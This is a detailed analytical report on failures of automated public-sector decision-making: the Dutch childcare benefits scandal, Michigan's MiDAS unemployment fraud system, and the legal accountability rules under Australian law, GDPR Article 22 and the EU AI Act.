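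The timing also counts against the algorithm as the main cause. The tax authority was already demanding full repayment before it had the model. The best-known group of victims came to its attention through a human investigation. In 2014, officials who suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud stopped the benefits of hundreds of its customers without first checking whether each of them had done anything wrong. To count as victims of bias, parents still don't have to show that the model selected them. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament, lists the five criteria, all of which concern what officials did: stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents, conducting a "zero tolerance" investigation, failing to ask for missing information, and refusing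 or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

The journalist Jesse Frederik made the fullest case for blaming the law in his 2021 book *Zo hadden we het niet bedoeld* ("That's not how we meant it"). He presents the scandal as a tragedy with few villains. Parliament wanted a generous benefit and strict fraud control, ministers delivered both, officials applied the rules, and judges deferred to what they thought the legislature intended. Frederik argues that racism and rogue officials played a smaller part than most people believe, and that focusing on them distracted the public from a law that also severely harmed parents nobody had profiled.

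Frederik is persuasive about the size of the debts, but the statute was more open to interpretation than his account might suggest. It required parents to repay any recoverable amount in full, though it did not clearly state that a missing €300 reduced the entitlement to zero. The tax authority interpreted it that way, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that interpretation. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that parents could keep benefit in proportion to the costs they had proved. Parliament had not rewritten the law in the meantime, so the milder reading had been available before.

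Officials also did things that no reading of the law required. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Palmen is now the junior minister in charge of compensation, and wrote the 2026 letter. The national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also criticised the parents' treatment in 2017. Parents fought on for years, some with case files in which officials had blacked out page after page. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority, in connection with a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

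The model made foreign and poor parents more likely to be checked at a time when a check could ruin them, and it flagged parents to officials without explaining why. It is unclear how many of the victims the model selected. The evidence best supports the view that the model and profiling by staff helped determine which parents were harmed, while the all-or-nothing rule and the collection methods determined how severe the harm was. Removing the model in 2013 would have made the system fairer, but it would still have been cruel. Adopting the court's 2019 interpretation in 2013 would have prevented most of the large debts that arose from small faults, but not the harm to parents whose benefits officials stopped on suspicion alone.

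### Resignations, fines and apologies

Responsibility for the benefit was split, much as in Robodebt. The social affairs ministry wrote the childcare law, and the finance ministry carried it out through the tax authority. Each ministry had several ministers over the years. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019 under pressure over his handling of the affair. By then, an official advisory committee had found institutional bias in the Eindhoven case.

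In November 2020 a committee of MPs questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), appeared on 17 December and found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised the tax authority and successive ministers. It also criticised parliament for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application.

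Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister from 2012 to 2017, resigned as leader of the opposition Labour Party on 14 January 2021. Rutte's cabinet resigned the next day. Eric Wiebes, the economics minister and a former junior finance minister, left office immediately. The other ministers stayed on as caretakers until a new government could take over.

In 2020 the finance ministry itself reported the tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination and extortion by officials. Extortion here means knowingly collecting money that people do not owe. On 7 January 2021 the prosecution service announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. It had found insufficient indication of either offence, and Dutch law largely protects the state itself from prosecution. It considered the matter one for politics and public administration. This resembles the later Australian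 finding that maladministration, however harmful, is often not corruption.

In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In April 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for the blacklist, which had held the names of about 270,000 people. Many of them did not know they were on it and could not get themselves removed. Staff were told to consider nationality and appearance, among other things, when judging the risk of fraud. The fines were large by Dutch standards, but one part of the state was paying another, and no official paid anything. They were useful mainly because they established authoritatively that the state had broken the law.

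The courts reviewed their own conduct, which is unusual. In October 2021 a working group of district court judges concluded that the district courts had followed the Council of State's strict reading of the law for too long and had failed to protect parents. The Council of State published its own review that November and apologised. Its judges had thought the law left them no choice, but acknowledged that they should have changed their reading sooner. They did so in a 2019 ruling, which came too late for parents who had already lost their appeals.

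A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, chaired by Michiel van Nispen of the opposition Socialist Party, reported in February 2024. According to DutchNews.nl, it found that cabinet and parliament had failed, government services had acted illegally and the legal system had fallen short. It criticised the Council of State for continuing to approve the all-or-nothing approach after its disastrous consequences had become known. It also blamed journalists and MPs for encouraging each other to demand tougher policies. It warned that the patterns behind the scandal persisted and that another could happen at any moment. Its recommendations included a budget of €100 million for the data protection authority and wider access to legal aid.

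These findings are hard to dispute, but they make it difficult to identify anyone who should face personal consequences. Thompson's complaint about inquiries that name nobody only partly applies, because the hearings exposed what particular ministers and officials had known. But nearly all the people who lost their positions were politicians, and the most senior of them soon returned to power.

### Why Rutte won the election

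The Netherlands voted from 15 to 17 March 2021, two months after the cabinet resigned. Rutte's centre-right party, the VVD, came first with 21.9% of the vote and 34 of the 150 seats, one more than in 2017. The four governing parties together rose from 76 seats to 78. They formed another government under Rutte in January 2022.

| Party | Connection with the scandal | Seats, 2017 | Seats, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
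| VVD | Led every government from 2010 | 33 | 34 |
| D66 | In the cabinet that resigned | 19 | 24 |
| CDA | In the cabinet; its MP Pieter Omtzigt helped expose the scandal | 19 | 15 |
| Christian Union | In the cabinet | 5 | 5 |
| Labour | In government from 2012 to 2017 | 9 | 9 |
| Socialist Party | In opposition; its MP Renske Leijten helped expose the scandal | 14 | 9 |

The most obvious explanation is the pandemic. The country was under a night-time curfew, and Rutte had led it through the previous year of the crisis. Support for governments often rises in a crisis, and the VVD had been far ahead in the polls since the spring of 2020. The resignation also did him little harm, because an election was due in March anyway and he continued to run the pandemic response as caretaker.

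The wide spread of blame probably helped Rutte too. Voters who wanted to punish those responsible had few alternatives. Labour had shared power with the VVD during the worst years, CDA leader Wopke Hoekstra was finance minister, and parliament as a whole had demanded action against fraud. Rivals can't easily use a report against one person when it finds fault with nearly everyone. Rutte could also present the whole cabinet's resignation as taking responsibility. Thompson observed that when political leaders take responsibility in this way, it tends to end the search for other culprits.

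The victims were also few compared with the number of voters. The 2020 estimate of about 26,000 parents equals 0.25% of the 10.4 million votes cast. Even if all of them had been VVD voters and had left the party, it would have lost less than half a seat. For voters to punish Rutte at the election, many people unaffected by the scandal would have had to rank it above the pandemic, the economy and everything else.

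Voters may have held Rutte responsible for the scandal and still preferred him to the alternatives, since a vote is one choice about many issues. He might also have won more seats without the scandal, and the national result cannot settle that. But the figures are inconsistent with a simple rule that governments lose votes after an administrative disaster. Exposing one did not reliably win votes either, given the losses of the CDA and the Socialists.

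Voters did reward one individual, Omtzigt, who was second on the CDA's list and received more than 342,000 personal votes. Soon after the election, a photographed note from the coalition talks suggested finding him a "position elsewhere". Rutte denied having discussed him, but the official record showed that he had. Parliament passed a motion of censure against Rutte, who narrowly survived a no-confidence vote. In 2023 Omtzigt founded a party that promised better government and won 20 seats. Anger about how the state treats citizens could evidently move votes once a party made it the central issue, but the party lost all its seats in 2025.

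### A recovery operation worth billions

In December 2020, days after the interrogation committee reported, the cabinet promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. Ministers hoped that a flat sum would be quick, but it attracted far more applicants than the 26,000 originally estimated. According to a February 2026 government letter published by the Dutch parliament, the recovery organisation had assessed every application, more than 69,000 in total, by the end of 2025. A little over 40,000 applicants, roughly six in ten, qualified as victims and had received an average of €40,400 each.

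About 60% of those recognised received exactly the €30,000 minimum after their full assessment, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. The remaining 40% must therefore have received about €56,000 on average. These basic payments total less than a fifth of the €11.3 billion the government has budgeted over the years. The budget also covers additional damage, private debts, payments to children, help from municipalities and the cost of running the operation. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget is heading towards €12 billion and that thousands of formal objections are still pending.

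In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents whose benefits the tax authority had stopped because they had supposedly not answered its letters. If the authority could not prove that it had sent the letters, assessors could treat the stop as unjustified, but records of the letters do exist. Palmen replied in the Finance Ministry's letter that NRC's account was incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show that a standard letter was sent, but not whether or how the parent responded, and that many parents qualified for compensation for several reasons.

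Palmen is right that the records alone don't prove 20,000 mistakes, but her argument doesn't establish how many there were. She accepts that finding out would require reassessing every parent, which she refuses to do because the state promised that recognition would be final. That is a defensible choice after what these parents went through, but it makes the number of people recognised a poor measure of how many the tax authority harmed. Frederik had criticised the flat payment on similar grounds, as a political gesture that paid some people far too much and slowed help for those with the greatest losses.

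The parents with the greatest losses are still waiting for full compensation. Those whose damage exceeds their basic payment can claim more, for example for lost income, a forced house sale or medical costs. More than 20,000 had done so by 1 June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in total. The original committee for these claims worked so slowly that it would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to finish, so the government has moved parents to two faster routes. MijnHerstel ("my recovery") is an online government service that uses fixed amounts for each kind of damage. SGH is a foundation that begins by having parents tell their story. By July, MijnHerstel had dealt with just over 500 parents, of whom about 75 had signed a settlement, and SGH had about 7,250 claims in progress.

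Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long as MijnHerstel, which can make an offer within a month. They may prefer a person to a form, and people whom a government office once labelled fraudsters have good reason to avoid another. In September, SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 to keep the government's end-of-2027 deadline within reach. At 300 a month, the claims it held in July alone would take two years to complete. By October the government was expected to miss the deadline, and Palmen told MPs that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

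Parents have gone back to court over the delays. Judges can order the benefits office to pay a penalty for each day a decision is late, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reports that two district courts have continued to impose them. During the scandal, district judges had mostly followed the Council of State.

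The families' other losses are harder to repair. The government had promised to reassess the files of all children taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for the time being. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of the mother whose benefits it had docked for eight years. The state argued that it had wronged only her, and that her children had already received a payment under a separate scheme. The court agreed that the benefit rules protected only the parent who applied, but ruled that the state also had a duty to consider the children's interests and could have foreseen what such large recoveries would do to the family's finances. The judges stressed that the case was exceptional and did not make the state liable to every child. They have not yet set the damages,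 and urged the two sides to settle.

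## What went wrong in Michigan's unemployment fraud system, and who answered for it?

Unlike the Dutch risk model, which only selected people for officials to check, Michigan's software could also find someone guilty of fraud, set the penalty and start taking the money. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, on 1 October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases automatically until August 2015. The agency later reviewed the unappealed fraud findings from that period and reversed about 70% of them. Some claimants received compensation, but no trial settled whether particular officials or suppliers were at fault.

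### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

To find fraud under Michigan law, the agency had to establish that it had overpaid a claimant because the claimant had intentionally misrepresented or concealed something important. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling in one of the later lawsuits, describes how MiDAS dealt with overpayment and intent.

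To find overpayments, MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. The agency asked employers for a weekly breakdown. If an employer did not provide one, the software averaged the quarter's wages over its 13 weeks, with the same risk of false debts as in Robodebt. In Khadija Cole's case, the agency recorded wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014, which she attributed to averaging. It decided that it had overpaid her $362 a week and charged her:

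- 13 × $362 = $4,706 in benefits to repay
- 4 × $4,706 = $18,824 as a penalty

An employer could also start a case by objecting to a claim, for example by stating that a worker had quit.

MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire to decide whether they had meant to mislead the agency. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. None of the eight possible answers to the second question was that the person met the conditions. The software's rules treated it as fraud if someone chose "I needed the money" or answered that someone else had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied giving false information. Failing to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post also counted as fraud. The US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases it reviewed resulted from unanswered questionnaires.

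People had many innocent reasons not to reply to the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so some had stopped dealing with the agency long before. Those who had chosen paperless contact received a generic email telling them to check their account. Others were sent a letter at their last known address, and if the post office returned it, the software kept using the same address. The questionnaire never used the word "fraud", as Judge Batchelder pointed out in her dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan.

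After a fraud finding, the software sent the claimant a notice demanding repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty and interest at 1% a month. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and usually four times for larger amounts. An agency lawyer testified that this penalty was the highest in the country and that most states charged 10% to 15%. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS requested their refunds from the tax authorities, and the agency could then take part of their wages. State auditors found that the agency left over 90% of calls to the number on the notices unanswered, Batchelder noted. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

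Some of the harm came from a technical fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a faulty transfer of old data, so the system often accused people without all the relevant information. But the rule that treated silence as proof of intent was deliberate. CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project, had recommended automation partly to overcome the reluctance of staff, who considered fraud findings too punitive.

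### How the state took $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk

Kristen Mendyk received unemployment benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. A former employer objected to her claim, and the agency investigated her in 2012 and again in 2013. On 4 November 2013 it sent a fraud questionnaire to a house in Saint Charles, Michigan, where her ex-husband lived. Mendyk testified that she had moved out in 2011 and never received the questionnaire.

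The agency recorded three fraud findings against her in November 2013 and January 2014, and sent the notices to the same house. In February 2014 it billed her for $9,355 in benefits, $22,702 in penalties and $691.15 in interest, a total of $32,748.15. Between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refund and wages. By the end of 2014, letters to her had begun to come back as undeliverable.

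In October 2016 the agency reconsidered her case and mailed her a new decision, which also came back. Mendyk filed for bankruptcy that December, and the agency went to court to stop the bankruptcy from erasing the debt. In April 2017 she signed a consent judgment in which she admitted the alleged fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70.

It is unclear from her file whether she had done anything wrong. Claimants had to keep their addresses up to date, and according to the agency's records, she had been checking her online account regularly since January 2014. A bankrupt person may also admit fraud just to end a dispute. But the agency took nearly $6,000 from her without making sure she had received the accusation.

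### How often were the fraud findings wrong?

The best-known figure, a 93% reversal rate, comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made on its own. Reviewers reversed 20,965 of these, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). News stories often apply the 93% to the whole system, and researchers have since used some of these stories in experiments on public trust. The final review was much larger and found a lower reversal rate. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the main results, and SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total number of reversals, 43,928.

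| Fraud findings covered | Number of cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: resolved by software, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: referred to an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review: all cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% |

Claimants had already taken another 4,955 cases through appeals. The state's Auditor General found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings people appealed, Michigan Public (2016) reported. That figure is probably a poor guide to the other cases, since people with a strong defence have more reason to appeal.

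According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, claimants in most reversed cases had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. A reversal therefore did not necessarily mean that the agency owed the person money. Reviewers also reversed every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. The reversal rates thus measure how often the agency lacked grounds to call someone a fraudster, and they overstate how often it was wrong about an overpayment. The penalty of four times the benefit, however, depended on intent.

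The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives 40,000 as the approximate number of people whose cases were under review, before anyone knew how many findings would be reversed. This figure is often reported as the number of people Michigan wrongly accused. The final review covered 49,910 people, who averaged about 1.26 cases each. If the reversals were spread evenly, they affected about 35,000 people. The federal court's higher figure of 67,740 individuals is probably a count of cases, because the reviewed and appealed cases add up to 67,739.

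### Why staff missed so many errors

Reviewers reversed 44% of the findings that investigators had handled, which is a terrible record for findings of intentional fraud but about half the reversal rate for those the software had resolved. The lower rate does not prove that human review halved the errors, because cases were not assigned at random and the software may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators.

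By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the finding had rested on wages averaged over a quarter. Averaging was the agency's normal practice, and staff who decided fraud cases followed the same decision rules as the software. An employee could therefore carefully confirm that MiDAS had applied the rules correctly and still approve a false finding. In another 15% of the reversals, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new, so the original staff might have caught those errors by calling the claimant.

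It was often unclear whether a human had decided a case. An employee opened several fraud cases against a claimant named Hyon Pak in December 2014, and the software closed them about four hours later. One employee testified that she saw no evidence of automatic decisions in his file. Another swore that she had decided the cases herself and that Pak had not answered the agency's questions, although he had answered three of its five questionnaires. The agency once estimated that about 14.8% of all fraud findings might have been automatic. In its final review, it classed 64% of the unappealed findings as resolved by computer.

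To correct a system like MiDAS, a human reviewer needs information the software lacks and permission to depart from its rules. Since August 2015, trained staff have had to make every fraud finding, and they contact the claimant or employer if they need more information.

### The deadline and damages fight in Bauserman

The first major lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in federal court in April 2015. In a February 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review its old fraud findings. The lawsuit that eventually won compensation, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in state court in September 2015.

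Grant Bauserman received benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. Unlike Mendyk, he knew about the accusation and protested in time, through the agency's website. The agency still seized his tax refund on 16 June 2015, before it had dealt with his protest. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had not misled anyone, and it declared its earlier decisions "null and void". It later returned his money.

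Bauserman also wanted damages. Anyone suing the state had to give notice within six months, and the agency argued that this period began when it notified him of its decision. On that view, his time ran out on 3 June 2015, 13 days before the state took anything from him. The state's Court of Appeals agreed with the agency in 2017, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed in 2019, holding that the harm occurred when the agency took a claimant's property. Bauserman and another claimant, Teddy Broe, were therefore in time, but a third, Karl Williams, was not.

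The next dispute was whether people could sue the state for money when it violated its own constitution. The agency argued that they could not, because unemployment law already gave them other remedies. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices ruled for the claimants. They held that courts can award damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. An adequate remedy must protect the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. The ordinary benefits appeal did not meet that test because it could not address the claimants' complaint, which was about how the agency had taken their property.

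Justice Viviano, joined by Justice Zahra, objected that only the legislature could create a right to damages. Justice Clement would have kept an older test, which she thought the claim failed. The dissenters had a serious point about who should decide how the state spends its money. But if the legislature provides no remedy, their position lets the state seize property without a fair process and owe only its return. At that stage the court had to assume that the claimants' account was true, so the ruling did not establish that the agency had violated the constitution.

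Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reported that the settlement covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. So few qualified partly because many people had never paid anything. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases with staff involvement. The deadline excluded others. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering at least 100% for everyone they could represent within the limits set by the Supreme Court.

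### Why no official or supplier faced a jury in Cahoo

In March 2017, Mendyk, Cole, Pak, Patti Jo Cahoo and Michelle Davison sued three government contractors and 19 agency employees in federal court. They argued that the defendants had deprived them of property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The officials claimed qualified immunity, a US doctrine that protects officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a right already clearly established in law.

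In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit appeals court allowed the due process claim to continue. It rejected the idea that the technology's novelty excused the officials, and observed that "MiDAS did not create itself". The claimants then had to support their allegations with evidence.

Much of that evidence appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, after MiDAS began running, and had the final say over its forms and rules. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that nobody had followed his advice. It is unclear whether he advised Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffett-Massey shut off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after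 staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, a Labor Department official told her that an automated system could not lawfully make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such restriction in the regulations.

The judge dismissed the claims against three officials who had not designed or approved the procedures. He also dismissed Pak's claim because it involved no constitutional injury. He wanted a jury to hear the case against Moffett-Massey and Geskey. He had already refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, because each person's claim depended on details such as whether they had received the notices. He still saw strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures failed basic due process.

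Moffett-Massey and Geskey appealed, and in June 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted them immunity by two votes to one. The majority wrote that it made no sense for MiDAS to decide whether someone had intended fraud, or to average wages. But the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants were no longer receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and that the agency had sent them notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took their money. The majority granted immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful. It added that it would have reached the same result if staff had done everything by hand.

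Batchelder argued that the harm occurred earlier, when the agency found the claimants guilty and imposed penalties. The only warning before that was the questionnaire, and she thought a jury should decide whether it was adequate. Her view seems closer to what claimants experienced, because a fraud finding disqualified them from benefits and put them in debt before anyone heard their side.

Both Bauserman and Cahoo depended on when the harm occurred. In Bauserman, the state case, the court dated the harm from the seizure, so the claim met the deadline. In Cahoo, the federal case, a similar view helped the officials, because it meant that claimants had received notices and a right of appeal before losing any property.

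The claims against two suppliers, CSG and FAST Enterprises, continued. FAST had designed the platform. The district court had found enough evidence that the companies helped cause the harm to let the case proceed. In January 2024 the four claimants settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies maintained that they would have won at trial, and the settlement left the extent of their responsibility undecided.

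### Who paid, and who lost a post

The state paid almost all of the refunds and settlements. In August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed, and the Bauserman settlement cost another $20 million. The suppliers' settlement was about a third of 1% of what Michigan had paid FAST alone since 2011, which Sugar Law Center's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it* puts at more than $51 million. The state had also profited from fraud penalties, some of which were presumably justified. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the budget, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

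In January 2017, Moffett-Massey's superior, Wanda Stokes, removed her as director and moved her to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported. Shemin Blundell, who had run the collections team and later the fraud investigation unit, became a local office manager in 2018. The court called this a demotion but gave no reason for it, and it found no sign that she had approved the unlawful procedures. Michelle Beebe, whom the state hired from Utah to run unemployment insurance, said she wanted to fix the problems and not place blame.

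Clay Tierney, who led the MiDAS project, was no longer a defendant by 2021. Moffett-Massey and Geskey never had to defend themselves before a jury. Australia's Royal Commission had to explain who made the important decisions and whether they should have known better. In Michigan, auditors examined the agency's procedures and courts ruled on particular legal claims, but neither had that broader task.

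### Has Michigan replaced MiDAS?

The agency stopped MiDAS from deciding fraud cases on its own but kept the rest of the system, which it was still using during the pandemic. In a reply to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that on ordinary claims MiDAS could flag payments to be stopped, send questionnaires, and create cases that led to overpayment demands and fraud penalties.

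Errors continued. Michigan Capitol Confidential described a later audit that found the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time because it had programmed the software incorrectly. It may have missed $840 million in penalties. In other cases, the agency again demanded money too soon. A class action called *Saunders* concerned people who believed the agency had wrongly asked them to repay pandemic benefits. Under the settlement, they could recover money they had repaid before the agency resolved their protests and appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). Bauserman had likewise lost his tax refund while his protest was pending.

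In 2022 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it would spend $78 million to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. As of January 2024 the agency expected the new system to be fully working in 2025, but it is unclear whether it met that date. In May 2025 a judge ended a pause on collecting overpayments, including those from the pandemic. In *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025), the agency promised clear guidance for people who would have to repay.

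## Who is legally answerable for an automated decision?

In Michigan, claimants could seek damages from the state, while two senior officials escaped personal liability. This fits the general rule that a public body answers for decisions its staff make in its name. The rule is part of administrative law, which governs how public bodies may use their powers. Parliament usually gives a power to an office, such as a tax commissioner. The commissioner can't decide millions of cases personally, so staff decide them under delegated authority, and the law treats their decisions as the commissioner's own. A court can declare such a decision unlawful, as an Australian court did in the Robodebt test case.

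The same rule normally applies when staff use software. Some statutes make this explicit, such as Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats certain decisions by a computer program as the agency's own. But the rule depends on the assumptions that somebody made a decision and that the body responsible can explain it. These are less likely to hold when software writes the letter or an outside company supplies a score. The rule is also little help to someone who receives bad advice, because there may be no decision to challenge.

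### The tax letter that was not a decision

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, a tax officer, discussed the request with both men by telephone. According to Celantano's notes, Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered whether to waive the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February 2015, it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for a letter to show his bank.

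Celantano entered some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. In the letter, dated 8 December, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich's bank lent him money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The office then told him it was still considering the interest. In August 2015 it wrote that the letter had been a mistake and demanded another A$361,222.47. It later waived part of the interest, but Pintarich argued that it had already waived nearly all of it in the December letter.

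Pintarich lost by two votes to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant A$839,115.43 would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act expressing it. Celantano, the tax officer, had sent the letter but had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

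Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal work and whether people outside the agency would understand it as a decision. Pintarich would have won on that test. Celantano was authorised to decide the request, and Pintarich had no way to tell from the letter that its contents were unintended. Kerr compared the case to an official dictating a letter, getting back a faulty version and signing it unread. He doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work, and wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

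Kerr's test suits automated systems better. When software handles a case from start to finish, no official reaches a conclusion about it. If courts applied the majority's test strictly, a person whose benefit the software had stopped might have no decision to appeal, and the agency might have no valid decision to justify stopping it. The majority avoided going that far by calling its test a general statement that might not fit every issue.

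Under Kerr's approach, a faulty template could commit an agency to thousands of decisions it never intended. But he noted that an agency can sometimes treat a seriously defective decision as legally void and decide again. The tax office chose not to argue this. If it had, it would have needed to show what was legally wrong with its own decision, which would have been fairer than telling a taxpayer that no decision existed.

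### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies will usually need the last of these exceptions, so a government can automate benefit decisions if it passes a suitable law.

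An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every output. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her, it gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that lenders made the decisions.

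In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges ruled that the score could itself be the decision. Their reasoning had three steps:

- "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation
- SCHUFA produced the score automatically
- the score significantly affected OQ, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when a score was too low

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had been treated as making a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Anna, whose caseworker in the earlier example saw only "stop payment", would face a similar problem.

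Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. Its effect on a public body therefore depends on what officials do in practice. If a housing office refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whom its software marks as high-risk, the score looks like the decision, even if an official signs each refusal. If another office refuses 40 of every 100 after examining their files, its officials are clearly exercising some judgement. The CJEU did not set a percentage. It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a score that only selects people for a check, as the Dutch risk model did, although a check that stops payments for months could have a significant effect.

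The CJEU requires any law that authorises automated decisions to let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, called the "controller", must be able to show that it complies. SCHUFA was a controller because it ran its own scoring business. A supplier that only processes data on an agency's instructions is usually not a controller, so the agency remains answerable and can't use the supplier's trade secrets as an excuse for not explaining a decision.

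### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses, called Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. Before using one, a public body must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and register its use. Once the system is running, the public body must:

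- assign human oversight to trained staff who have the authority to intervene
- monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties in applying the Act partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring many older systems into compliance.

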